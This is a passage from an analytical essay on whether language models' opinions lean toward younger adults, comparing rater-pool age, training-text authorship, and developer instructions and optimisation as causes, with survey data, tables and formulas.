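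The remaining study, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), comes closest to preference tuning itself. Elle put 493 OpinionQA questions to seven openly available reward models, turned the scores for each question's answer options into an opinion distribution, and compared it with each group's. When the age groups were ordered by how closely each model matched them, the order was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. With four age bands, swapping two neighbouring bands gives a correlation of 0.80. Reward models therefore seem to share a pattern by age, but Elle doesn't specify in the text which age group they match best.

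The result for education is clearer. The seven reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, so on education they resemble davinci more than OpenAI's later tuned models. If reward models generally pulled language models toward educated people, these seven should have matched graduates best. However, OpenAI did not use these models, and at least one, Starling, learned from AI feedback instead of human ratings.

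### The results side by side

In the table, "toward young" means the models matched or served younger people better, and "toward old" means the reverse. The sizes come from different scales, so they cannot be compared between rows.

| Study | Survey and place | Models | Direction and size of the age difference | Base model compared with its tuned version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Pew polls, United States | Nine from OpenAI and AI21 Labs | Toward young, 0.000 to 0.029 with the usual prompt | Yes |
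| Liu and colleagues | World Values Survey, results for ten countries | Six, including GPT-3.5 | Toward young in most categories in the US and China, weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria; ranks only | No |
| Wightman and colleagues | European Social Survey, 30 countries | Ten commercial models | Youngest and oldest both below average, but varies by model; spread below 0.051 | No |
| Elle | Pew polls, United States | Seven reward models | Similar order of age groups across models; no direction or size stated | No |
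| Wang and colleagues | International Social Survey Programme, more than 30 countries | GPT, Llama and Qwen models, told the person's profile | Toward old in two subject areas; about 38% accuracy for people aged 56 and over | No |
| Li and colleagues | EU Loneliness Survey, four countries | Three, told the person's age group | Toward young in two models, which overstated older adults' loneliness by about 0.6 to 2.0 points | No |
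| *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* | Test of voting advice | A language model as adviser | Slightly toward young when compared with an expert model, toward old when compared with actual votes | No |

Only OpinionQA compares base models with tuned versions, so the later studies cannot show whether preference tuning creates or widens an age gap. Researchers could test this by giving the same survey to the base and tuned versions of a model and comparing the age gaps. Developers such as Mistral and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have released models in both versions.

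## The case that young rater pools cause the gap

The usual explanation is that developers hired mostly young people to judge answers, the reward model learned what those people preferred, and the language model learned to write answers like that. This could happen without anyone excluding older adults on purpose. Developers' surveys show that the raters behind several early models were young, so the dispute is about whether the models picked up young people's opinions from those raters' judgments.

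### How old the raters were

Ouyang and colleagues sent a voluntary, anonymous survey to the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, and 19 replied. The published percentages correspond to five people aged 18–24, nine aged 25–34, two aged 35–44, two aged 45–54 and one aged 55–64. No respondent was 65 or over.

About 23% of American adults are 65 or over, so a pool of 40 with the same mix would include about nine. The survey doesn't prove that OpenAI had no contractors that age, because only 19 of the roughly 40 answered. If two were 65 or over, a random sample of 19 would miss both about 27% of the time. But two people are too few to represent everyone over 65, and the reward model could not have separated their personal tastes from the preferences of their generation.

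Other rater pools were also young. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study, surveyed 21 of its raters, who compared summaries of Reddit posts. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) reports the ages of American crowdworkers who checked a chatbot's replies for safety. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports the ages of the British raters of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow.

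| Rater pool | Younger raters | Oldest raters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries | 67% under 40 | 0% aged 60 and over |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 74% under 35 | 0% aged 65 and over |
| Google, LaMDA safety raters | 45% under 35 | 4% aged 65 and over |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | 48% under 35 | 3% aged 65 and over |

A larger, more recent pool has a similar age distribution. Of the 1,095 participants in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), 485 (44%) were aged 18–30, and only 46 (4%) were in the oldest group (60 and over).

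Rater pools seem to be young mainly because of where developers recruit. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018) examined workers in ten countries on CrowdFlower, a website that offers small paid tasks. Workers were young in every country, and most were between 18 and 34. Google's researchers acknowledge that their pool has too many people aged 25–34 and say this is expected given how they recruited.

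A company that wants older raters may also face a legal obstacle. Ouyang and colleagues say they could not legally hire contractors based on demographic criteria. Researchers who recruit survey participants, however, can set quotas, as *Chain of Alignment* (2024) did in a project that brought the public's views into model training. It used the website Prolific to recruit a sample that matched American adults by age, gender and party. In that sample, 35% were 55 or over, compared with 37% of adults in the census.

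Yet matching the age mix did not make the sample typical in other ways. Participants were less likely to be Protestant than the public (31% versus 46%) and more optimistic about AI than Americans overall. Santurkar and colleagues suspect that widowed people and frequent churchgoers are also hard to recruit through the usual crowdwork companies. A developer could therefore hire the right number of older raters and still miss many of the opinions that distinguish older adults from younger ones.

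Age tables also show how many raters are in each age group, but not how many judgments each group made. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 324 American crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful replies from Anthropic's models. About 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attempts. If work on preference comparisons is just as uneven, the ages of a few dozen very active raters matter more than the average age of the pool.

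Some of the people whose judgments train a reward model don't appear in any table of raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic trained its reward models on comparisons its researchers had assembled from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on crowdworkers' comparisons. People who use those sites therefore influenced the reward models without being hired as raters.

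### How missing raters change the reward

Suppose that a reward model has to score two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the two scores, r_A and r_B, to the probability p that a rater prefers A:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Solving for the difference gives r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)). If raters choose A half the time, the difference is zero. If they choose A less often, the difference is negative, and training pushes the language model toward B.

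Now suppose, as an invented case, that older raters prefer A 70% of the time and younger raters prefer it 30% of the time. The standard reward model sees the prompt and the answers but not the age of the person who compared them, so it can only learn the average of the pool. With 5% older raters, A wins

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.32

of the comparisons, and the difference in reward is ln(0.32 / 0.68), or −0.75. The table gives the result for other pools.

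| Older raters in the pool | Comparisons won by A | r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |
| 5% | 32% | −0.75 |
| 23% | 39% | −0.44 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 |

Raising the share of older raters from 5% to 23%, their share of American adults, removes about two fifths of A's disadvantage. But B still wins. On a question that divides the generations this sharply, a perfectly representative pool would still give the higher reward to the answer that younger people prefer, because there are more of them. (How far the language model then moves toward B depends on the optimisation step.)

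The pool's age mix matters more when younger raters are nearly undecided. If they choose A over B 48% of the time and older raters choose it 70% of the time, A wins 49% of comparisons in a pool with 5% older raters and 53% in a pool with 23%, so the higher reward switches from B to A. The rater explanation is therefore most plausible for the many small choices on which younger people have no strong view, and least plausible for issues on which younger and older people clash.

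Some projects combine several people's rankings, which can further reduce a minority's influence. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes an open project in which volunteers wrote and ranked an assistant's replies. The project required three independent rankings of each set of replies and merged them with a voting method called ranked pairs. With only two replies, that method amounts to a majority vote. In the first example, with 5% older raters, A wins 32% of individual comparisons but only about 24% of majority votes among three randomly chosen raters, so the difference in reward widens from −0.75 to −1.14.

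Combining judgments can make labels more reliable. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three raters' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting removes errors when raters disagree out of carelessness, but if the disagreement reflects a real difference between young and old, it also removes some of the older raters' preferences. OpenAI usually collected only one judgment per comparison, so this applies more to OpenAssistant than to InstructGPT.

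All these figures depend on a 40-point or 22-point difference between older and younger raters, and real differences may be much smaller. If the two groups ranked answers the same way, changing the age mix would have no effect.

### Where raters' opinions could enter

A small share of InstructGPT prompts involved contested opinions. Contractors marked 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgment. If those rates hold for all 33,207 prompts, about 2,600 asked for opinionated content and about 370 for a moral judgment, which is enough to let raters' views influence the reward directly.

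The raters also chose many of the subjects that the prompts covered. In the first stage of tuning, OpenAI trained the model on example answers to 12,725 prompts, and raters wrote 11,295 of those prompts. Ouyang and colleagues let the raters invent any tasks they liked, as long as the tasks were varied. A group mostly in their twenties and thirties will probably ask more about job applications than about retirement.

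Personal taste could also affect judgments that have nothing to do with politics. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. OpenAssistant, by contrast, told its volunteers not to rank replies by their personal beliefs and to put accuracy and helpfulness first. This rule probably keeps out some open partisanship, but it is less likely to keep out a preference for a certain tone or a sense of what is obvious, which raters may not recognise as beliefs.

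"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback", a 2020 OpenAI paper, said that where people might disagree about how a model should behave, the groups it affects should be among the raters. This principle is a good reason to recruit older raters, but it doesn't establish that their absence caused the differences in OpinionQA.

### Users as a second source of young judgments

People who use a chatbot can influence its training too. OpenAI's customers supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts on which contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT's reward model, and all of the prompts in the optimisation step. They entered these prompts in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models, where a notice warned them that OpenAI might train future models on what they typed. The customers had no part in ranking the answers, so they influenced what the model practised on but not which answers were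 treated as good.

ChatGPT's users can also judge its answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) notes that users in 193 countries could give feedback by January 2024, and describes this as a significant gain in diversity over the contractors. The users certainly represent more nationalities, but whether they are also more diverse in age depends on who uses chatbots.

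In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked more than 5,000 American adults about their use of AI.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use a chatbot | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use one daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Ever use ChatGPT | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |
| Ever use Claude | 10% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

About 49% of American adults use chatbots, including 24% who use them daily. Since people aged 65 and over are about 23% of adults, they make up roughly 11% of chatbot users and 7% of daily users. Both figures are well below their share of the adult population but above the 0% to 4% in the early rater pools. If developers gave more weight to ordinary users' feedback and less to contractors' judgments, older adults' influence might rise. The share of older adults who use chatbots is also growing quickly, from 12% in 2024 to 23% in 2026.

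Some kinds of chatbot conversation are still much more common among the youngest adults. One in five adults under 30 turns to chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of people aged 65 and over. These conversations are likely to involve family, relationships and how to live, which are also subjects of opinion polls. In a 2025 report quoted by Fortune, OpenAI said that college-aged Americans embrace ChatGPT more than any other group.

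Older users may not represent older adults in general either, because 77% of Americans aged 65 and over never use a chatbot. Pew Research Center (2026) found that among non-users of all ages, 60% cite lack of interest as a major reason, 54% cite concern about their personal information, and only 29% cite not knowing how to use one. The older people who do rate a chatbot's answers are thus probably more interested in AI, and more comfortable with it, than most people their age. Giving their feedback extra weight would correct older adults' share of the feedback, but it might not make the feedback reflect what most older adults think.

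The size of this second source is hard to estimate. InstructGPT's use of customers' prompts is documented, but Santurkar and colleagues noted in 2023 that the datasets behind OpenAI's commercial systems were not public. Even when users can rate an answer, their ratings may not be used to train a reward model.

### How closely the models resemble the raters

The best direct evidence for the rater explanation is that OpenAI's tuned models matched the opinions of groups resembling their raters relatively well. In OpinionQA, these groups were liberal, well-educated, high-income and less religious people. Santurkar and colleagues write that they "line up with the demographics of the crowdworkers" in the InstructGPT survey, whom they describe as mostly young Southeast Asian and white people with degrees.

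They caution in a footnote that "we cannot draw the conclusion that our approach recovers the RLHF crowdworker distribution" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They had no information about the raters behind OpenAI's commercial models, so the 19 people in the survey may have had little to do with text-davinci-003.

Even if the survey is a fair guide to those raters, it supports only part of the comparison. It asked about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not about income, religion or politics. Education is therefore the only one of the four traits favoured by the tuned models that the survey covered. On that trait the raters and models match well, as 89% of respondents had a degree and the later tuned models moved toward graduates' opinions.

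The survey also allows a check on age, and the results fit the rater explanation poorly. If the raters' opinions had pulled the models toward people like themselves, tuning should have improved the match with young adults relative to older ones. Instead, with the usual prompt, OpenAI's tuned models had smaller age gaps than its base models.

The alignment score could be hiding the effect of young rater pools, because text-davinci-003's most likely answers might still be those of young people. Santurkar and colleagues published no such check for age, so this possibility could explain why the prediction failed, but it isn't evidence that young rater pools cause the gap.

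The raters' nationality is a bigger complication. About 17% of the survey's respondents were American, while 22% were Filipino and another 22% were Bangladeshi. Young graduates in Dhaka and Ohio may disagree about guns or Joe Biden, so comparing a model's answers with those of American age groups may be a poor way to detect these raters' influence. That could explain why OpinionQA shows no clear shift toward the young. But it weakens the original argument just as much, because if these raters' opinions were unlike those of young Americans, the raters' youth is not an obvious reason for a model to match young Americans better than old ones.

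Religion raises a similar doubt. Most Bangladeshis are Muslim, yet Muslims are among the groups that OpenAI's tuned models did not favour. American Muslims and Bangladeshi contractors are different populations, and a handful of survey responses can't settle the point, but the mismatch suggests that raters' traits are a weak basis for predicting a model's opinions.

### What reward models prefer

If raters' opinions reach a language model through the reward model, they should be visible in the reward model itself. Elle tested seven reward models: three from the OpenAssistant project, plus Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling and UltraRM.

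Elle calculated opinion distributions from the models' scores. Each option's share is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all the options. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Overall agreement with people's opinions depended mostly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was much more consistent across models. Less educated Southerners and people with household incomes under $30,000 ranked well. People in some religious groups and at the political extremes ranked worse.

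Educated young raters should have produced nearly the opposite result. In the pools with published figures, graduates made up 89% of raters for InstructGPT, 85% for OpenAI's summary study and 66% for Anthropic's crowdworkers, compared with about a third of Americans in the census figures that Anthropic used. On income too, the seven reward models look more like untuned davinci than like text-davinci-003.

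The income result is firmer than the education result because the ranking of groups by how well the reward models matched them was more consistent across models for income. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.91 for income and 0.42 for education.

One reply is that these reward models may have learned from very different people than OpenAI's raters, or not from people at all. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers. The paper that introduced Beaver describes training from human feedback, but Starling learned from feedback given by an AI. An AI judge might still pass on the preferences of the people who rated its own answers, but that is a remote connection to any particular rater pool.

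Another reply is that developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, started with a version of GPT-3 that had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and some further training on public datasets. A reward model could therefore keep opinions that the language model had learned from the web, especially on subjects that few comparisons cover. Its raters might have moved it toward graduates' opinions, but not far enough for it to match graduates better than any other group.

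Elle's results can't rule this out, because they describe finished reward models and not the language models they started from. But the reply also weakens the case that young raters cause the gap. If raters moved a reward model only slightly, most of its opinions came from somewhere else, and an age gap in the finished model could have too.

Bare survey answers may also not be a fair test. Developers train reward models to compare whole replies to users' requests, and a reply of only "a somewhat good thing" is unlike most of their training data. Elle varied the format of one survey question and found that the order of the scores did not change significantly. This suggests that punctuation and layout have little effect on the order, but it doesn't show that a reward model would favour the same opinion in a long, carefully written reply.

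The seven reward models rank the age groups in a similar order, even though volunteers supplied the judgments for some of them and an AI supplied them for at least one. This agreement is a small piece of evidence about whether young rater pools cause the gap. The judgments may all trace back to similarly young people, but it is at least as plausible that the reward models share an age pattern because their underlying language models learned from similar text.

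## The case that the gap comes from the training text

The base models tested in OpinionQA already have an age gap, so their training text is the obvious place to look for its cause. If people under 30 write far more of that text than people over 65, a model that predicts it well should give answers closer to young people's.

Santurkar and colleagues also suggest that training text may explain which groups' opinions a model reflects. The four base models they studied came from two companies, yet all were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. All four had learned from snapshots of the internet, so the researchers think the models may "mimic similar pools of human writers". The researchers don't test this idea or estimate how old those writers were.

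### How the mix of writers could shift an answer

Take a question with two options, A and B, and suppose that all the relevant text comes from people under 30 and people aged 65 and over. Older writers favour A at a rate q_o, younger writers favour it at a rate q_y, and older writers produce a share w of the text. A base model that has learned this text perfectly gives A the same probability as A has in the text, which is

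p = w × q_o + (1 − w) × q_y

With two options, a group's alignment score is 1 minus the distance between p and the group's own rate. If D is the size of the difference between q_o and q_y, the score is 1 − wD for younger adults and 1 − (1 − w)D for older adults. Subtracting the second from the first gives

age gap = (1 − 2w) × D

If older and younger people differ by 10 percentage points and older people write a tenth of the text, the gap is 0.08. It shrinks to 0.05 when older people write a quarter of the text and disappears when they write half. If they write a tenth, an average difference of only about three points between the generations would produce davinci's observed gap of 0.025.

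The age of writers leaves much of davinci's mismatch with older adults unexplained. In the 10-point example, the model scores 0.99 with younger adults and 0.91 with older adults. davinci scored 0.795 with younger adults and 0.770 with older adults, so most of its mismatch with older adults also appears with younger adults.

In real training text, writers quote people they disagree with and write far more about some subjects than others. The form of the prompt also matters, because a question with lettered options looks more like an exam paper than an argument on Reddit. The text that shapes a model's survey answers might therefore be a small and unusual part of the training data.

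### How old web authors are

Web pages rarely give their authors' ages, so the available figures describe the users of particular sites. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, report that 26% of American adults used Reddit in the first half of 2025, up from 18% in 2021. Adults under 30 were far more likely to use it than older people. About 40% of college graduates used it, compared with 15% of people with a high school diploma or less.

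Gottfried and Park also give figures for daily use of four other platforms.

| Daily users | 18–29 | 65 and over | High school or less | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 49% | 45% | 56% | 47% |
| YouTube | 66% | 27% | 48% | 47% |
| TikTok | 47% | 5% | 29% | 16% |
| X | 18% | 4% | 9% | 11% |

These figures all measure use, which is a poor proxy for how much people write. Someone who only watches videos contributes no text, and the people who post most may differ from the typical user. The surveys also took place years after developers collected the text for the OpinionQA models.

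Pew Research Center (2026) lists Wikipedia among the sources that developers use to train language models. Wikipedia has better data on its writers, though the data are old. In April 2011, the Wikimedia Foundation surveyed more than 5,000 editors in 22 languages (Price, 2011, *Now Available*). About 53% were under 30 and 28% were 40 or over, with no separate figure for people aged 65 and over. According to Meta-Wiki's *Editor Survey 2011/Profiles*, the editors were older than the Foundation had believed, and 61% had a degree.

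The writers of early Wikipedia were young, and some of what they wrote in 2011 is presumably still on the site. But Wikipedia's rules require editors to keep their own opinions out of articles, so the writers' youth probably affected which subjects got long articles more than it affected what a model learned about the morality of abortion.

### What quality filters might do

Developers filter web text before training on it, and a filter can favour some writers over others. OpenAI built WebText, part of the training text for its early GPT models, from web pages that Reddit users, many of them young, had linked to and upvoted.

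Filters that favour edited prose could work in the opposite direction, since people who write books and newspapers are probably older than the average forum user. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) found that Google's BERT and related models were generally more socially conservative than GPT models. They suggest this is because the BERT family was trained more on books, which tend to be less liberal than modern web text. For the later GPT models, they also name human feedback as a possible cause of the difference.

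The best evidence on filtering is about politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified sampled documents from the training text of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. In OLMo 3's broad web collection, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1. In the more heavily filtered collection that its developers used late in pretraining, the ratio was 1.66 to 1. On each of the eight policy issues studied, the documents leaned the same way across the three models' pretraining collections, although the strength of the lean varied on some issues.

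If filtering has as little effect on age as on politics, it neither creates nor removes the age gap. Nobody has shown that its effect on age is that small, though, because the classifiers were used to detect political positions, not the writer's age.

Three of the four base models in OpinionQA matched conservatives better than liberals, and the fourth, davinci, matched the two about equally (0.773 and 0.774). Younger Americans are on average more liberal, so left-leaning text could produce an age gap by itself, but these results don't fit that explanation.

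### Experiments that change the text

Feng and colleagues took two models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and trained them further on six collections of text. These were a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning collection from news outlets, and the same three from Reddit. They then gave the models the 62 statements of the political compass test, which produces an economic and a social score, each between −10 and 10.

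The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, a large shift in the liberal direction, but most shifts were small. On average, Reddit text moved that score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training on more text, or on the same text more times, did not push the scores to the extremes.

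Feng and colleagues also split each collection at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most models ended up further from the political centre after training on the later text than after training on the earlier text. This is fairly good evidence that pretraining text can change a model's opinions, at least in small, old models that had already finished their original training.

Ceron and colleagues studied newer models without changing their training text. They compared the positions in each model's training documents with the model's answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, and found an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For OLMo 3, the correlation between the positions in its main web collection and the base version's answers was already 0.92 before any tuning.

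That is what one would expect if models pick up opinions in pretraining, but the test is weaker than it looks. Each correlation rests on only eight policy issues. The pretraining collections are also so similar (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably correlate well with one it was never trained on.

*OpinionGPT* (Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2023) comes closest to an experiment on writers' age. The researchers tuned separate versions of Meta's Llama 2 on replies from Reddit forums that ask only certain people to answer. They trained one version on 15,500 replies from AskOldPeople, and others on replies from forums for teenagers and for people over 30. When asked about their favourite sport, the "old people" version answered bowling and the teenage version answered ice hockey. The researchers judged opinions mainly by reading the models' replies, which is not very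 reliable. Their summary table gives "no" as the "old people" version's answer on stricter gun laws, but the full reply begins with "Yes".

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of OpinionGPT, built on Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. Tuning the model on a group's own Reddit replies improved the match with its survey answers for all ten groups, including "old people", defined here as everyone born in 1980 or earlier. But the model still represented old people less well than most of the other groups. Williams and colleagues suggest that Reddit may contain too little text from people of that age.

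Each tuned version of Phi-3 was compared only with its own group, so the results don't show whether older people's text brings a model closer to older people than other groups' text would. The tuned versions also gave more varied answers than the original Phi-3, and that alone could improve the match with every group.

None of these studies varied the age of the people who wrote the pretraining text, and no one seems to have published an experiment that did.

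### Young writers, but also educated ones

If a model's opinions came from the people who write the most online, they should also be closer to those of the groups that write more when people are grouped by traits other than age. The next table compares Reddit's users with the groups that OpinionQA's base models matched better.

| Trait | More likely to use Reddit | Better match with the four base models |
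|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 30 | Under 30, in all four |
| Gender | Men | Men, in all four, by 0.003 to 0.010 |
| Party | Democrats | Democrats in two, Republicans in two |
| Education | Graduates | People who did not finish high school, in all four |

The education results are a serious problem for the authorship explanation. The base models matched the opinions of people without a high school diploma better than those of postgraduates by 0.026 to 0.039, and in each model this difference was larger than the age gap. Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors are unusually well educated, so if authorship explained the gaps, the models should have matched postgraduates better.

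These two sites are a small part of the web, so other text could still explain the gap, but it's hard to name a source whose writers are both young and less educated. Facebook's daily users are less educated than average but hardly younger. TikTok's are both, but TikTok is mostly video, and the OpinionQA base models are too old to have learned much from it. Time online doesn't settle the question either, because Wightman and colleagues found good matches with both the heaviest and the lightest internet users.

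A better defence is that the opinions expressed in the text matter, regardless of who wrote it. Graduates may write a lot of text that contains few opinions, such as manuals, encyclopedia entries and news reports. This could explain the education result, but it makes the age profile of web authors much weaker evidence, because young people's text might contain few opinions too.

Defenders could also dismiss the education result by arguing that base models' answers to survey questions are close to random. They would then have to give up their main evidence too, since the base models' age gap comes from the same answers.

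### Whether the gap follows the text

If the training text causes the gap, tuning should change it little. The gap did change little between AI21's two models, but it was a good deal smaller in OpenAI's text-davinci-001 than in davinci, which fits this explanation less well.

Models that learned from similar text should have similar gaps. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports scores by age for five newer models that gave a percentage for each answer to OpinionQA's questions. The scores below are out of 100.

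| Model | 18–29 | 65 and over | Age gap | Less than high school | Postgraduate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 0.4 | 88.8 | 92.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 87.5 | 87.3 | 0.2 | 84.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89.7 | 87.9 | 1.8 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
| Mistral Large | 86.9 | 83.9 | 3.0 | 82.7 | 85.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 68.9 | 62.1 | 6.8 | 69.2 | 64.0 |

The age gap ranges from almost nothing to 6.8 points across the models. A range this wide is hard to attribute to training text if the models were trained on similar text. Ceron and colleagues found that the political content of three open models' training text was similar, and the same may be true of other content and other models. But the developers of four of the models compared here do not publish their training text, so it could differ more.

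Mistral Large and Qwen matched the opinions of young people and of educated people better, as one would expect if they learned from text by Reddit's users. But these are tuned models, and early raters were also mostly young graduates, so the result fits the rater explanation equally well.

OLMo 2 has the largest gap and, like the old base models, best matches the opinions of the least educated people. It is by far the smallest of the four models whose size or class is known, and its scores are low for everyone, so it may simply be bad at estimating percentages.

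The OLMo models are nevertheless the best candidates for a direct test, because their developers publish the training text. Researchers could estimate the ages of the people who wrote part of that text, train two small base models that differ only in how much of their training text comes from older writers, and give both the same survey before any tuning. They could present the questions as a conversation between an interviewer and a participant, as Grief-Albert and colleagues did, because a base model can continue a conversation more naturally than it can pick a letter from a list.

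## The case that developers' instructions and training methods cause it

Developers decide what raters should look for, whether people or an AI model do the rating, and how strongly the ratings change the model. Each decision can shift the opinions a model expresses, whatever the ages of its raters or of the people who wrote its training text. If these decisions matter most, a company could recruit a representative rater pool and still produce a model whose answers are far from older adults' opinions.

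### Instructions and behaviour documents

Anthropic's public collection of comparisons, HH-RLHF, gives some idea of how much instructions can matter. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in one part of the dataset and the less harmful reply in the other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained one reward model on each part and a third on both. They then gave all three models pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

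The reward model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness data and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The two sets of data also contain different conversations, so the instructions are not the only difference between them. But raters' ages seem unlikely to explain a gap of almost 49 points.

That test was about safety. On contested topics, the relevant instructions are those on what stance the model should take, and some companies now publish them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the framework on October 29, 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization,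 honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version drops most of the detailed style advice but keeps objectivity as one of its firmer defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one merely because the person seems likely to welcome it. A woman who mentions that she is 80 should therefore get the same default answer on immigration as anyone else. The rule is a sensible guard against flattery, but it makes the default answer, which most age comparisons measure, depend on what OpenAI counts as objective.

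Someone has to decide which questions have a factual answer and which call for neutrality. If older adults more often hold a position that the developer treats as a mistake, a model that follows the developer's instructions will match them less well, even if raters' opinions play no part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Those cases are presumably left to whoever applies the Model Spec.

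A model could also follow such a document perfectly and get a poor alignment score. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes three goals for a model on a disputed question: covering the views people hold, faithfully following a perspective someone specifies, and giving each answer as often as people give it. Being objective by default and offering other perspectives on request is close to the first two goals, but OpinionQA's score measures the third.

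There is less evidence that these documents have changed models' survey answers. Infobae reports that OpenAI told users its models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the Model Spec. The Model Spec is also too recent to have influenced the OpenAI models in OpinionQA. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, which emphasised "intellectual freedom", meaning that AI should help people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions. Surveying models trained before and after such a change could help show whether it affected their answers, though other parts of the training would have changed too.

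### AI feedback

Developers can use a written document to replace human raters as well as to instruct them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares OpenAI's reorganisation with Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses a written "constitution" of principles to guide a model's behaviour. In this kind of AI feedback, a language model receives a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picks the answer that better fits the principle. Its choices train a reward model, as a human rater's would.

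When a language model judges answers against a written principle, no human rater's age can directly affect the judgment, and hiring older raters would not change it. But the model's judgments can still reflect opinions from its training text and perhaps from earlier human ratings, because a principle such as "choose the more balanced answer" leaves plenty of room for them.

Elle found a similar order of age groups in Starling, a reward model trained on AI feedback, and in the other reward models. This limited evidence does not suggest that AI feedback produces a distinct age pattern. If the written principles mattered most, Starling should have differed more from the others.

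### A political lean without political raters

Reward models can develop a political lean even when their training data contain almost no political content. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used scientific questions, facts about people and places from Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and about 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by AI. They found political content in about 2% of one of these four collections and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training.

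The researchers trained base models of three sizes from the Pythia family on each collection, which gave 12 combinations. They had the resulting reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores. Larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was clear on labour unions, climate and energy, but on taxes the models scored the right-leaning statements higher.

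Three reward models from the RAFT, OpenAssistant and UltraRM projects, all trained on ordinary preference data, also leaned left. But Fulay and colleagues show that rewarding true statements can be enough to produce a left lean, even without liberal raters.

The researchers could not identify the source of the lean. To test whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared some wording, such as more negatives, they trained a much cruder model that uses only short sequences of words. That model reproduced the lean on the AI-written facts but not consistently on the other three collections. The Pythia models may have learned to associate certain political positions with accuracy during pretraining, in which case truthfulness training only brought out an association that was already in the text. The study cannot rule this out, because a base model has no reward scores to compare with the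 later ones.

A model's political lean is also an unreliable guide to which age groups' opinions it matches. UltraRM appears in both studies, and the reward models that Elle tested best matched less educated Southerners, who are not the most left-leaning group in America. A reward model's preference for left-leaning statements in matched pairs evidently doesn't determine whose survey answers it resembles. Similarly, OpenAI's tuned models in OpinionQA moved toward liberals without a consistent increase in the age gap.

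### How optimisation enlarges a majority

The last step of preference tuning can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a number, β, multiplied by a standard measure of the difference between the two models' probabilities, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The model with the highest average reward after this penalty has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines:

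tuned probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

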